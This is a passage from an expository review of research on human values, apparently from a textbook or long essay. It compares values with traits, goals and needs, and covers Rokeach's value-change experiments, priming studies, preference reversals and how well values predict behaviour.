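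Parks-Leduc and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared individualistic with collectivistic countries, or strict with loose social norms. Four of the 50 correlations differed significantly by individualism and seven by strictness, and chance alone would produce two or three in each comparison. The two meta-analyses used different characteristics of countries, so both could be right.

### How much overlap would make values redundant?

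If benevolence were just another name for agreeableness, the two scores still would not correlate at 1. With average reliabilities of .73 for agreeableness and .72 for benevolence, they would correlate at about √(.73 × .72), or .73. The actual average was .45. Dividing .45 by .73 gives .62, which is an estimate of what the correlation would be without measurement error. (The meta-analysis gives .61 because it corrected most of the studies individually.)

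Even after this correction, two tests of the same quality rarely agree perfectly, because their questions differ. A fairer standard is how well two personality questionnaires agree. Two widely used tests of the five traits, the Big Five Inventory and the NEO, have corrected correlations ranging from .83 for extraversion to .97 for agreeableness. If value questionnaires were just more personality tests, some values should come close to these figures. The average of .61 for benevolence is well short of them, and most of the other correlations are far lower.

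However, the true correlation between agreeableness and benevolence varied between studies. Parks-Leduc and colleagues estimated that it lies between .39 and .82 in the middle 80 per cent of settings. The upper end is about as high as the agreement between the two tests of extraversion, so in some settings benevolence scores may add little to agreeableness scores.

The choice of questionnaire accounts for some of this variation. The correlation between agreeableness and benevolence was .46 in studies that used the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks about abstract words, and .71 in studies that used the Portrait Values Questionnaire. For extraversion and power, the figures were .14 and .43. Many portraits describe how a person behaves as well as what is important to them. One woman, for example, wants to live in secure surroundings and "avoids anything that might endanger her safety". A cautious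 respondent might say she resembles this woman because they behave alike, even if security is not important to her. This supports critics who say the portraits partly measure personality.

Some of the apparent effect of the portraits may, however, come from the personality test. Nearly half of the people who answered the portraits came from one website, and they all took the Big Five Inventory, which correlated more strongly with many values than the NEO did. A proper test would give the same people both value questionnaires and one personality test.

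Two further errors affect the estimates, and they work in opposite directions. The reliability figures ignore day-today changes in mood, so they are probably too high and the corrected correlations too low. People also rated their own traits and values. Anyone who likes to appear kind will claim both to be helpful and to care about helping, which raises the correlation. Having friends rate the person's traits would remove much of this second error.

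A value could also be redundant if the five traits together predicted it, even if it matched no single trait. The meta-analysis does not report how much of each value the traits jointly explain, but the correlations allow a rough estimate. If the five traits were unrelated to one another, as the Big Five model intends, the share of a value's variation that they jointly explain would be the sum of its squared correlations with them. For benevolence the sum is .13² + .61² + .05² + .07² + .01², or about 40 per cent. It is about 30 per cent for self-direction and only 10 per cent for hedonism. Trait scores are somewhat correlated in practice, so these figures are approximate, but by this estimate the traits leave most of the variation in every value unexplained.

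Variation in values that traits do not explain is only interesting if it is related to something else, and it is. In the study by Roccas and colleagues, religiosity was related mainly to values and hardly to traits, while positive mood was related mainly to traits. Later studies have found much the same for religiosity and for satisfaction with life. In *Personality and Politics*, Caprara, Schwartz and colleagues (2006) compared values and traits in 3,044 Italian voters and found that values better predicted which coalition people chose.

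Roccas and colleagues took their results as support for the idea that values influence behaviour more through deliberate thought than traits do. On this view, the timid man might speak up at a meeting he has had all week to prepare for, but stay silent when someone insults his friend without warning. But religiosity and mood test the idea only indirectly, since neither shows what people do when they have time to think.

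Psychologists also partly created the separation between traits and values. When Gordon Allport studied traits in the 1930s, he left out words that evaluate a person's character, because he thought traits should be neutral descriptions. Later personality tests kept much of this division. A newer model, HEXACO, adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which its developers define with adjectives such as "sincere", "loyal" and "fair-minded". Parks-Leduc and colleagues think this trait largely measures values, and left it out of their analysis because it is not one of the Big Five. Had they included it, they might have found another strong correlation. The data therefore show only that Schwartz's values differ from the Big Five, not that values differ from personality in general.

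### Values and goals

Schwartz holds that every value is a goal, but not every goal is a value. According to Steinert, the psychologist Kurt Lewin distinguished the two more sharply. Lewin thought that values are ideals nobody can ever reach, and that they guide people's choice of concrete goals they can reach. For example, a mother who values fairness may aim to leave her savings equally to her three children. She achieves that goal when she signs the will, but fairness can still guide her later choices.

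Lewin's criterion works for fairness but not for many other cases. Keeping fit and being a good father are goals that nobody finishes either. Rokeach's list of values includes a comfortable life and a world at peace, which people could in principle achieve. People would presumably still value peace once they had it, but this doesn't distinguish values from goals, because someone who reaches a healthy weight also wants to keep it.

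Schwartz distinguishes values from other goals by their breadth. A novelist may want to finish chapter six, publish the book, become a successful writer and create something original. Creativity is on Schwartz's list of values and publishing the book is not, but there is no obvious point between them where values begin. If goals can be abstract and lifelong, this criterion makes values the broadest goals rather than a separate kind of thing.

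Approval separates values from goals better than breadth or duration does. A gambler might arrange his jobs, his marriage and his holidays around gambling for thirty years while wishing the whole time that he could stop. Gambling is as broad and lasting a goal for him as most values are, but he does not think it worth pursuing. Schwartz's definition of values as desirable goals excludes it only if "desirable" means worth desiring, as it did for Kluckhohn, and not merely desired.

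People can also value something without trying to bring it about. A retired soldier may value a world at peace but do nothing to promote it, so peace is not one of his goals in the ordinary sense. Values can affect how people pursue their goals, too. Oyserman describes them as giving a general rationale for more specific goals and favouring particular methods of reaching them. For a student who wants a medical degree, valuing honesty rules out cheating to get it, even if honesty is not a second goal.

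Research that measures both values and goals has mostly looked at fairly specific goals. In studies of tasks at which people can succeed or fail, those who value power tend to want to outdo others, and those who value self-direction tend to want to master the task. People who value security tend to want to avoid doing worse than others, and those who value benevolence tend to want to get on well with them. Parks-Leduc and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Parks and Guay in which traits and values related differently to the content of people's goals and to how they strove for them. These findings fit the idea that values underlie specific goals, but the studies don't test whether values differ from equally broad goals.

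That would be hard to test with questionnaires. Parks-Leduc and colleagues regard the first half of the portrait about security ("It is important to her to live in secure surroundings") as a direct measure of a value, because it describes a goal that matters to her. A questionnaire about life goals could use the same sentence. If the two questionnaires agreed closely, their shared wording would explain it, and if they disagreed, the most likely cause would be some other difference in the items. Researchers could learn more by asking people separately how hard they are trying to achieve a goal and whether they think it is worth having, because the gambler would answer those two questions very differently.

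Pincus (2024) goes further in *Values as Motives*. After reviewing the leading definitions of values, he argues from this overlap that they all attempt to describe human motives, specifically emotional needs. He proposes a framework of twelve such needs to replace the growing number of lists. This would give research on values, goals and needs a shared vocabulary. But the framework would also need a way to mark which motives a person approves of, in order to distinguish the gambler's urge from the mother's fairness.

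### Needs, norms and interests

Rokeach thought values were the form that needs take in people's thoughts, and Schwartz traces his ten values to the needs of individuals and groups. Hitlin and Piliavin objected in 2004 that values and needs cannot be the same because "need" suggests biology. Pincus replies that needs exist at many levels of abstraction, from keeping the body in balance to recognition and a purpose in life, and that values are simply emotional needs. He is right that biology is a poor criterion, since a need for recognition is no more bodily than a value. But abstraction alone does not make a need a value. A politician may know he needs applause and despise himself for it, and a hunger striker puts a value ahead of the need for food. Pincus also cites in support Schwartz's account of values as representations of needs, but a representation is not usually the thing it represents.

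Norms are easier to separate from values. Oyserman observes that two societies can both value achievement but have very different norms about what to achieve, how to achieve it and when. A person can also reject a norm because of a value, as a conscientious objector does when his country expects him to fight. Questionnaire answers may still reflect both.

Allport and Vernon, whose test mixed values with interests, did not quite equate the two. According to Steinert, they thought of a value as an interest that motivates behaviour combined with an attitude that shapes how a person sees and evaluates things. An interest alone only shows what holds someone's attention. (Some critics go further than Allport and Vernon and would replace values with interests or personality altogether.)

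The table shows where each criterion separates values from the other concept. "In principle" means that the criterion distinguishes clear cases of the two, and "in data" means that people's scores also differ as the criterion implies.

| Compared with | Proposed criterion | Where it separates values |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | A value is a single belief | Neither |
| Attitudes | People have only a few values | Neither |
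| Attitudes | A value is not tied to an object | Neither, since attitudes can have abstract objects |
| Attitudes | A value is a standard for judging other things | In principle |
| Traits | A value is what a person holds important, not what the person is like | In principle, and in data for the Big Five |
| Traits | People use values to justify what they do | In principle |
| Traits | Values are learned and traits inherited | Neither |
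| Goals | Nobody can finish achieving a value | Neither |
| Goals | Values are broader | In principle, but only by degree |
| Goals | The person thinks a value worth pursuing | In principle |
| Goals | A person can hold a value without pursuing it | In principle |
| Needs | Needs are biological | Neither |
| Needs | A person can have a need without approving of it | In principle |
| Norms | A value is the person's own standard, not other people's expectation | In principle |
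| Interests | A value concerns what is worthwhile, not what holds attention | In principle |

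## Experiments that change, prompt or elicit values

People who rank equality highly also tend to favour civil rights. This correlation could arise because the value produces the attitude, because the attitude produces the ranking, or because a liberal upbringing produces both. An experimenter can test the first explanation by leading one group to rank equality higher and leaving another group alone. The first group's support for civil rights should then rise only if it depends on how much they value equality. Experiments also reveal how easily rankings change, which helps show whether they measure anything lasting.

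### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

In the 1960s, psychologists who wanted to change attitudes usually either persuaded people to act against their attitudes or told them that someone they respected disagreed. In the summer of 1966, Rokeach began testing a third method at Michigan State University. He tried to make people aware of inconsistencies already present in their beliefs, on the theory that people who become dissatisfied with themselves will change. The procedure became known as *self-confrontation*.

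McLellan's thesis *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (1974), written with Rokeach's guidance, describes the steps of the main experiment. Students ranked Rokeach's terminal values and then guessed how Michigan State students ranked them on average. The experimenter showed them a table of the real averages from 298 students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. The students then reported whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they were active in it. A second table showed that opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low, while activists ranked it above freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might care only about their own freedom. Finally, the students compared their own rankings with the tables and marked which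 of their rankings they were satisfied with. A control group only ranked the values.

Nobody asked the students to change anything, but Rokeach expected that a student who considered himself fair-minded and noticed he had ranked equality fourteenth would be dissatisfied with himself and move it up.

The researchers tested the students again after three weeks, three to five months, and fifteen to seventeen months. The experimental group generally ranked freedom and equality higher than before, and the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, the experimental group's racial attitudes had become more egalitarian than the control group's. The students also received a letter asking them to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, for a dollar. Rokeach reported that about a quarter of the experimental group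 responded, compared with about a tenth of the control group.

McLellan wanted to know which parts of the procedure produced its effect. He tested 300 white students, randomly assigned them to five groups three weeks later, and tested them again four weeks after that. The table shows the average final ranks given by the 287 students in the analysis, adjusted for their earlier rankings. A lower number means a higher priority.

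| Group | Students | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 56 | 7.55 | 4.87 |
| Without ranking their own values in the session | 57 | 8.60 | 4.33 |
| Without the experimenter's interpretation | 62 | 9.17 | 5.52 |
| Without other students' rankings | 58 | 9.14 | 5.95 |
| Control | 54 | 9.42 | 5.75 |

Students who went through the full procedure ranked equality 1.87 places higher than the control group did, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Leaving out either the interpretation or the other students' rankings removed the effect. Students who did not rank their own values in the session still moved freedom up, but their change in equality was only marginally significant.

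The figure of 1.87 probably overstates the procedure's effect a little. In this group, equality fell by 0.56 places between the first session and the experimental one, before anyone had tried to influence it, then rose by 1.52. From the first session to the last, it rose by only 0.96 places, while it fell by 0.13 in the control group. By that comparison, the procedure raised equality by about one place in the ranking of eighteen values.

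### Did the students only give the expected answers?

Participants may guess what an experimenter hopes to find and respond accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk is clear here because the experimenter strongly implied to the students that ranking equality low was selfish.

McLellan's results provide some evidence against this explanation. The students who saw no one else's rankings heard much the same interpretation and could have guessed which answer the experimenter approved of, but their rankings hardly changed. Conformity to the average student does not explain the results either, since the average student ranked equality tenth or eleventh. Some students may have wanted to resemble the activists, however. McLellan also describes a 1972 experiment by Rokeach and Cochrane in which the procedure changed values as much in an anonymous classroom as in a face-to-face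 interview, where the wish to please should have been stronger.

The replies to the NAACP are the hardest result to attribute to demand effects, because the appeal arrived months after the experiment, had no obvious connection with it, and asked for money.

These replies still do not show that the change in values made students join. Students read in the second table that people who care about others' freedom are active in civil rights, which is itself an argument for becoming active. In one of Rokeach's preliminary experiments, a group that never saw this table moved equality up their rankings, though somewhat less than the group that received the full procedure. But three months later, their attitudes to black people and equal rights had changed less than the control group's. McLellan suggests that without the table fewer students became fully aware of their inconsistency. A simpler explanation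 is that the table changed attitudes directly, so values and attitudes changed together only when the message dealt with both.

Hollen's 1972 doctoral thesis, *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, provides better evidence that attitudes follow values. Students first judged how far various public measures would help or hinder "a world of beauty". A week later, some of them read a message arguing that this value deserved a higher rank. They ranked it higher and became more favourable to related measures, with greater change for measures they had judged more helpful to beauty. The changes had not faded in a subgroup Hollen retested a month later, although McLellan notes that this subgroup was not random.

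Hollen's result also raises a problem for Rokeach's theory, under which ordinary persuasion should not change values for long. McLellan replies that the message was a form of self-confrontation, because it worked by making students aware of a gap between their values and their view of themselves. Brown (1972), in *Attitude Change and Values*, also sees the two messages as similar, but calls Rokeach's a form of persuasion.

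McLellan deals with a failed replication in a similar way. In 1971, Waddell adapted the procedure to try to make black students at a southern university more militant by encouraging them to rank "black value system" above "a world at peace". The experimental and control groups differed in their values immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later, and their attitudes never differed. Waddell concluded that the theory was weak. McLellan answers that the students may not have thought of themselves as opposed to peace, so ranking peace highly would not have contradicted their view of themselves.

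This could be true, but McLellan acknowledges that no research on value change, including his own, had yet tried to measure how participants saw themselves. Without that measurement, a defender of the theory can explain any success by saying that the message matched people's self-image and any failure by saying that it did not. In a fair test, researchers would ask people beforehand how egalitarian they consider themselves, and predict that only those who claim to be egalitarian but rank equality low will change.

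Appeals to values also failed to persuade voters in a study by Homant, which tested messages about a graduated income tax shortly before a referendum on it. Among 163 registered voters, messages appealing to an important value had no more effect than messages appealing to an unimportant one, or than no message at all. Homant blamed a confusing ballot and voters' lack of attention, both of which are common outside laboratories.

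### The Great American Values Test

Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube used self-confrontation in a television programme. A conference programme reproduced by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2024) describes *The Great American Values Test* as a half-hour film made for research. In 1979, stations in the Tri-Cities area of eastern Washington broadcast it on all three commercial networks at once, while the researchers arranged for viewers in nearby Yakima not to receive it. The presenters told viewers how Americans ranked freedom, equality and a world of beauty, and asked them to consider what their own rankings implied.

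In their 1984 book about the experiment, the researchers report that people who watched without interruption changed their values and related attitudes in the intended direction. Some weeks later, groups working against racism, against sexism and for the environment asked residents of both areas for money. Those who had watched without interruption gave several times as much as people who had not watched.

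The comparison between viewers and non-viewers is weaker evidence than it looks, because people chose whether to watch and whether to stay to the end. Suppose each city has 1,000 households, of which 200 enjoy serious programmes and would give $5 to such appeals anyway, while the other 800 would give $1. If the programme has no effect and only those 200 watch it, viewers will still give five times as much as non-viewers, even though both cities will give the same total of $1,800.

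Comparing everyone in one city with everyone in the other avoids this problem. It also makes it less of a problem when people drop out of the study, because researchers can count donations from people who would never return a questionnaire. But it leaves only one city in each condition, so a local dispute about pollution in either could affect the result. The experiment is impressive evidence that a single broadcast might influence conduct, but it needed to be repeated in more cities, and nobody appears to have done that on the same scale.

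### Should anyone do this to people?

Critics objected that the researchers were changing people's basic priorities without asking them first. McLellan's students thought they were giving their reactions to some ideas about values. When he called them back to repeat the questionnaires, he told them he had revised the tests in response to their comments. Even the information sheet at the end did not mention that he had expected their values to change. The television audience could not consent in advance, because telling them the purpose would have spoiled the experiment.

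Rokeach knew that the work would raise such questions, and he presented an early report at a 1970 symposium called "Human Behavior and Its Control". One defence is that the students received true information about other people's rankings and drew their own conclusions. McLellan adds that an experimenter can probably move values only in directions that fit how people already see themselves, so the method helps them live up to their existing standards rather than imposing new ones.

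Later experiments make this second defence doubtful. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues used invented averages to move some students' rankings towards values such as forgiveness and social justice, and other students' rankings towards values such as authority and wealth. Each student's self-image is unlikely to have supported whichever values the experimenters assigned. The changes may not have lasted, since the researchers measured them in the same session, but the defence needs evidence that only welcome changes last.

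### Moving one value and watching the others

Maio and his colleagues were mainly interested in Schwartz's circle. Maps of ratings cannot show whether values lie on opposite sides because pursuing one interferes with pursuing the other. But if that is the reason, making one value more important to people should make its opposite less important and leave the importance of values a quarter of the way round the circle unchanged.

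In one experiment, 175 students at Cardiff University ranked sixteen values, four from each of the circle's broad groups. Students in four experimental conditions then saw made-up rankings in which other Cardiff students had put one of these groups at the top, read a flattering account of people who hold such values, and explained in their own words why students might prefer them. A control group worked on a memory task. Everyone then ranked a different set of sixteen values, so nobody could copy the order they had seen.

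In every experimental condition, the new values from the promoted group rose by 2.3 to 2.7 places on average, and those from the opposite group fell by 1.8 to 2.6 places. Those from the other two groups did not change significantly more than they did in the control condition.

In a ranking, some values must fall when others rise, whatever people think of them, but this does not determine which ones fall. When self-transcendence values rose by 2.34 places, self-enhancement values fell by 2.60 and the other two groups hardly moved. If the loss had been spread evenly, each of the three groups would have fallen by 0.78. The fictitious rankings had placed the opposite values at about the same level as the unrelated ones, so they had not singled out the opposite values for a low position.

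This is stronger evidence for the circle than most correlations, but it does not prove that students felt a conflict. They may have assumed that someone who cares a lot about social justice would not care a lot about wealth, and answered to fit that stereotype. The researchers questioned everyone afterwards and excluded nine people who had suspected something, but this would miss students who followed the stereotype without thinking about the study's purpose.

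The circle's predictions about lasting change remain largely untested. Researchers searched five databases for experiments that tried to change values in Schwartz's scheme and found 25, reported in 14 articles. Most of the experiments were done with university students.

### Interventions that last

In *Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin (2011) expect values to resist change more than attitudes do because values are central to a person's sense of self. But they also think that people have some choice about their values, and that these can change through deliberate thought or more automatic processes.

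In 2014, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv published a half-hour programme that combined both routes. Participants did exercises that emphasised the importance of helping others and had them persuade themselves of it. Control participants did similar exercises about whether personality can change. The three experiments involved 142 students in total. Benevolence ratings rose in the United States and again in Israel, where participants also became more willing to volunteer. In the third experiment, the increase lasted at least four weeks.

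The comparison group did an equally long and uplifting set of exercises, which improves on Rokeach's design, where the control group only ranked values. The programme also didn't rely on false information. But it made the welcome answer fairly obvious to participants, and the experiments averaged 47 people each, too few to estimate the effect precisely.

Russo and colleagues tried something similar online with 140 high-school students during the COVID-19 pandemic (*A web-based prosocial intervention can shape adolescents' values*). They aimed to strengthen self-transcendence and conservation values, both of which concern relations with other people, and concluded that such a programme can shape adolescents' priorities.

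Body weight is a useful outcome because participants can't change it merely by wanting to please the experimenter. *Value self confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* describes a 1988 field experiment by Schwartz and Inbar-Saban. They first found that people who had succeeded in losing weight valued wisdom more than happiness, compared with those who had failed. They then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to self-confrontation about these two values, group discussion or no treatment. The self-confrontation group lost more weight than the others over two months and kept it off for another year.

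Participants in this group also came to value wisdom more relative to happiness, and the researchers suggest that this is why they lost weight. But successful dieting could instead have changed their values, since people who manage to refuse dessert may start to think of themselves as wise. Being told what successful dieters are like could also have encouraged both changes. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure helped people lose weight, but weaker evidence that valuing wisdom more was the reason.

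### Prompting a value without changing it

In priming experiments, researchers remind participants of a value, usually through a task that participants think is about something else, and then observe what they do. The researchers do not try to change anyone's priorities.

In 2002, Verplanken and Holland published six studies of values that people regard as central to who they are. Priming environmental values led people to pay more attention to environmental information and choose greener products, but only if those values were central to them. If the priming had only planted the idea of buying green products, it should have influenced everyone. The studies therefore suggest that people can hold a value that doesn't affect a choice until something reminds them of it, which would help explain why questionnaires often predict behaviour poorly.

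Maio and colleagues followed their experiment on rankings with four on priming. In the last, 107 students sorted and memorised words that expressed achievement or benevolence or, in the control group, the names of foods. They then had five minutes to find words hidden in a grid of letters, and afterwards the researcher asked whether they would take part in future studies without pay. Students primed with achievement found more words than the control group and volunteered less time. Those primed with benevolence volunteered more time and found somewhat fewer words, though the difference in words found was only marginally significant.

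The other experiments gave more mixed results:

- *Modesty.* Among 116 students, those who had unscrambled sentences about tradition were less inclined than the control group to deny having faults, and those primed with stimulation were more inclined to. The primes had no significant effect on how far students claimed good qualities.
- *Cleanliness.* The researchers gave 58 students a leaky pen and sticky crayons. Students primed with security reached for a wipe or a new pen earlier than those primed with self-direction, but neither group differed significantly from the control group.
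- *Curiosity.* Among 60 students, those primed with self-direction asked for more information about quiz questions they could not answer than those primed with security did. Again, neither differed significantly from the control group.

Some of these primes were very close to the behaviour that followed. The security words included "clean" before a test of cleanliness, the self-direction words included "curiosity" before a test of curiosity, and the benevolence words included "helpful" before a request for help. Such words can suggest an action without activating a value. Effects in the opposite direction, such as the drop in volunteering after achievement words, are more informative because "ambitious" does not obviously suggest refusing to help.

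Results like these also need replication because similar experiments have since failed to replicate. The word-search test followed a well-known 2001 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, in which words about achievement improved people's performance. In 2013, Harris and colleagues reported two close replication attempts of an effect from that research, with 98 and 66 participants, and neither found the effect. In Maio's last experiment, the behaviour that matched the prime differed from the control group's by nearly a standard deviation, which is surprisingly large for a brief memory task.

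The strongest check would be a large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their predictions and analysis methods before collecting data. Neither the value-priming experiments nor Rokeach's procedure appears to have had one by 2026. Rokeach's procedure has at least succeeded repeatedly, over several decades and for different outcomes, though many of the early successes came from his own students and colleagues. The increase in benevolence has been repeated in two countries, but by the same team. The evidence for priming is weaker, especially where it consists of one small experiment for each behaviour.

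### Values that few people have reasons for

In social psychology, a *truism* is a belief that nearly everyone in a culture shares and hardly anyone questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth. Because people rarely hear truisms attacked, they have little practice defending them. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that the same is true of values.

The researchers reasoned that if people had already worked out good reasons for their values, recalling those reasons should not change how they rate the values. If people had no reasons ready, they would have to invent some on the spot, and might then rate the values differently. In the first of three experiments, people who analysed their reasons for particular values did change their ratings. In the second, ratings changed only when the experimenters had not given participants arguments supporting the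 values. In the third, the same effect appeared across people who differed in various personal characteristics.

Another implication is that a belief lacking support should be easy to attack, and that practice in defending it should help. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) tested this in *The vulnerability of values to attack*. Participants who first came up with arguments for equality, or answered arguments against it, were less persuaded by a later message attacking equality than those who had not prepared.

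These findings matter for measurement because a questionnaire records how people feel about a value when they answer it. If Ana has just spent twenty minutes arguing about honesty with a colleague, she may rate honesty differently than she would have before the argument, even though nothing has happened to make it more or less important in her life. It would be hard to say which rating is her real one.

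These findings also matter for how values are defined. Kluckhohn required people to consider a value justified, and a truism meets that condition only weakly, because people feel sure that a justification exists without knowing what it is. Rokeach's theory fits truisms better. He thought that parents teach each value as an absolute, and a child who learns to be honest without exceptions has no particular need to learn why.

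But people can hold a value without having reasons for it. Many people would never torture an animal for fun, though they might only be able to say "because it's cruel" if someone asked them why. In other research, people who explained why they liked a jam or a poster also changed their preferences, apparently because they relied on whichever reasons were easiest to put into words. The experiments on values show that people's ratings can depend on reasons they have just thought of, but they don't show that the values guiding people's conduct are equally unstable.

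### Two bets and two answers

A more radical possibility is that people often have no settled preference for a question to reveal, and construct one when someone asks. The most famous evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- *The safe bet* gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
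- *The long shot* gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet is worth $3.95 (.99 × $4 − .01 × $1), and the long shot is worth $3.94 (.33 × $16 − .67 × $2).

When people choose between such bets, many take the safe one. But when they own each bet and must name their lowest selling price for it, many of the same people ask more for the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic called this a *preference reversal*.

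Suppose Ana chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $5, and is willing to buy or sell at those prices. A dealer sells her the long shot for $5. He then offers to swap it for the safe bet, which she accepts because she prefers it, and he buys the safe bet back for $3.80. Ana now has neither bet and $1.20 less than she started with.

The usual explanation is that people focus on different features when they price bets than when they choose between them. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the $16 prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When choosing, they give more weight to the near certainty of winning. Carelessness would not explain the results, because it should produce the opposite mistake about as often, with people choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, and this seldom happens.

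This finding has replicated much better than the priming effects. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated it with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that it was an artefact of psychologists' methods. They paid participants real money, ruled out several economic explanations, and found the reversals anyway.

### Is there anything to elicit?

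The question became practical when governments began using surveys to put a price on nature. In *contingent valuation*, researchers ask people how much they would pay to protect something that nobody sells. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, cite surveys about wetlands, water quality, groundwater and forest wildlife, along with critics who say that such surveys measure intentions instead of behaviour and leave out important information. Gregory and his co-authors recommend that researchers stop assuming respondents already have a price in mind, and instead help them build one step by step from the considerations that matter to them.

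In a 1991 article on eliciting values, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked in the title whether there is "anything in there". He contrasted two views. On the first, people have a definite answer to almost any question about what they want, and researchers only need to ask it clearly. On the second, people have definite answers only to familiar questions and must work out the rest from a few basic values. Fischhoff thought the truth could lie anywhere between these, depending on the subject. People are more likely to have a settled answer if they have experienced the consequences, have had time to think, and do not have to weigh very different things against each other. Putting a price on a distant wetland meets none of these conditions. Fischhoff (2005) placed psychologists' objections to contingent valuation within a general account of how to elicit values.

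Fischhoff's second view presupposes that people hold basic values such as equality or security, because they need some basic values from which to construct their more specific answers. A woman may have no idea what a wetland is worth to her in pounds and still be sure that she cares about nature more than about luxury.

The gambling results may not apply to value questionnaires, which do not ask for prices and which use ideas, such as "honesty", that are more familiar than a 33 per cent chance of $16. In the experiment on what parents want in their children, ranking and rating gave almost the same average order. The two orders should have been very different if the order of people's values were mostly a product of the format.

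However, averages could hide reversals in individuals. A person who ranks loyalty above honesty but rates honesty higher would be the closest parallel to the two bets. A few such cases would only show that people make mistakes. To show that question formats construct priorities, researchers would need to predict the direction of the reversals in advance. For example, they might expect ratings to favour values that everyone praises, and rankings to favour those a person would least like to give up.

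Other evidence suggests that each of Fischhoff's views is right about a different part of a ranking. In Hollen's repeated rankings, the values in the middle moved much more than those at the top and bottom. Similarly, preference reversals are common when two bets are about equally attractive, but would disappear if one offered a near certainty of $4,000. People may know that family comes first and social recognition last, but make up the order of the ten or twelve values in between because the survey requires one.

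Trade-offs between values are probably even more constructed. Someone can be certain that she values honesty more than politeness without a fixed idea of how much rudeness a small gain in honesty would justify. If so, a ranking can accurately describe her broad priorities but still be a poor guide to what she will do when both values are at stake, because she will decide how to balance them only when she has to.

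### What moves when a value moves

Experiments have shown that an intervention of less than an hour can change people's measured priorities, sometimes for months, and that attitudes and conduct often change with them. Showing that the change in priorities caused the other changes is much harder, because researchers cannot alter a value directly. They can only deliver a message, an exercise or a prime, each of which may affect conduct in other ways. Someone who hears a talk about honesty may rank honesty higher and also return an overpayment, but he may return the money only because the speaker mentioned that decent people do.

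Campbell and Fiske's approach to measurement suggests a partial solution. Researchers could raise the same value by very different methods, such as feedback about rankings, a debate and a month of voluntary work, without mentioning the conduct they plan to observe. If the same conduct followed each time, and its extent varied with how much the value had changed, the value would be the most plausible common cause. Hollen's experiment partly followed this design, because his students had judged in advance which measures served beauty, but he used only one method to change the value.

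A change in how people rank values after Rokeach's procedure would not show whether a general value had changed or only an attitude to one issue. Ruth and Carl might both rank equality higher afterwards, Ruth because equality in general had become more important to her, and Carl only because he had become keener on school integration. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to ask about issues the procedure did not cover.

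## Studies of behaviour, change over time and twins

Ana's high rating for honesty should help to predict what she does the next time a supplier makes a mistake if it reflects a principle she lives by, but it may predict very little if she was only describing herself in flattering terms. Researchers have tried to find out which is the case by comparing people's value scores with their behaviour, with their own scores years later, and with their twins' scores.

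### How well values predict behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, chose common acts meant to express each of Schwartz's ten values. They compared people's value scores with how often those people performed the acts, using self-reports and ratings by partners and peers. Each set of acts correlated most positively with the value it was meant to express, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly between values.

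Studies are more likely to find a link between values and behaviour if they choose acts that obviously express a value. Asking a man whether he values tradition and whether he observes religious holidays is close to asking the same question twice. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues avoided this in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019) by using a ready-made list of 209 everyday acts, such as ironing, gambling and visiting a museum. They asked 703 Polish adults how often they had done each in the past year, and measured their values about two weeks later.

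Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest were between tradition and religious acts, such as praying (.34), and between independent thought and buying a book (.32). Giving money to charity was unrelated to either form of benevolence (−.01 for both). Skimina and colleagues then combined the ten acts that correlated most strongly with each value, reversing the scores of those with negative correlations. The table shows these results beside Bardi and Schwartz's, with a figure for each part of any value that Schwartz later divided.

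| Value | Link in Bardi and Schwartz | Correlation with the ten best acts in Skimina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Strong | .45 |
| Stimulation | Strong | .33 |
| Self-direction | Moderate | .45 (thought), .29 (action) |
| Hedonism | Moderate | .37 |
| Power | Moderate | .37 (resources), .32 (dominance) |
| Universalism | Moderate | .34 (nature), .27 (justice), .25 (tolerance) |
| Achievement | Marginal | .34 |
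| Benevolence | Marginal | .32 (dependability), .31 (caring) |
| Conformity | Marginal | .30 (rules), .30 (not upsetting others) |
| Security | Marginal | .28 (personal), .27 (societal) |

The figures in the last column are too high because the researchers picked the ten acts after seeing the results. In a sample of 703, the ten largest of 209 correlations would average about .09 even if the value had nothing to do with any of the acts. Ten such acts combined would correlate with the value at about .28 if they were unrelated to one another, and at somewhat less if they tended to go together, as many everyday acts do. The correlations for tradition and independent thought are well above that level, but those below .30 are weak evidence of a link between value and behaviour. A fairer method would be to pick the acts using one half of the sample and calculate the correlation in the other half.

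The average correlation across all nineteen values was .32, which means a value accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in behaviour (.32²). If people are split at the median on both measures, about 60 in every 100 high scorers on the value will be in the more active half, compared with about 40 in every 100 low scorers. This difference matters when comparing large groups, but it is a poor basis for predicting what one person will do.

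Traits seem to correlate with individual acts slightly more strongly than values do. Skimina and colleagues cite a similar study of the Big Five in which the ten acts most strongly related to each trait had average correlations with it of .18 to .36, depending on the trait. In their own table, the equivalent averages for values run from about .11 for caring to .27 for tradition. Traits have an advantage in this comparison because they are partly defined by how a person behaves.

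### Who reports the behaviour

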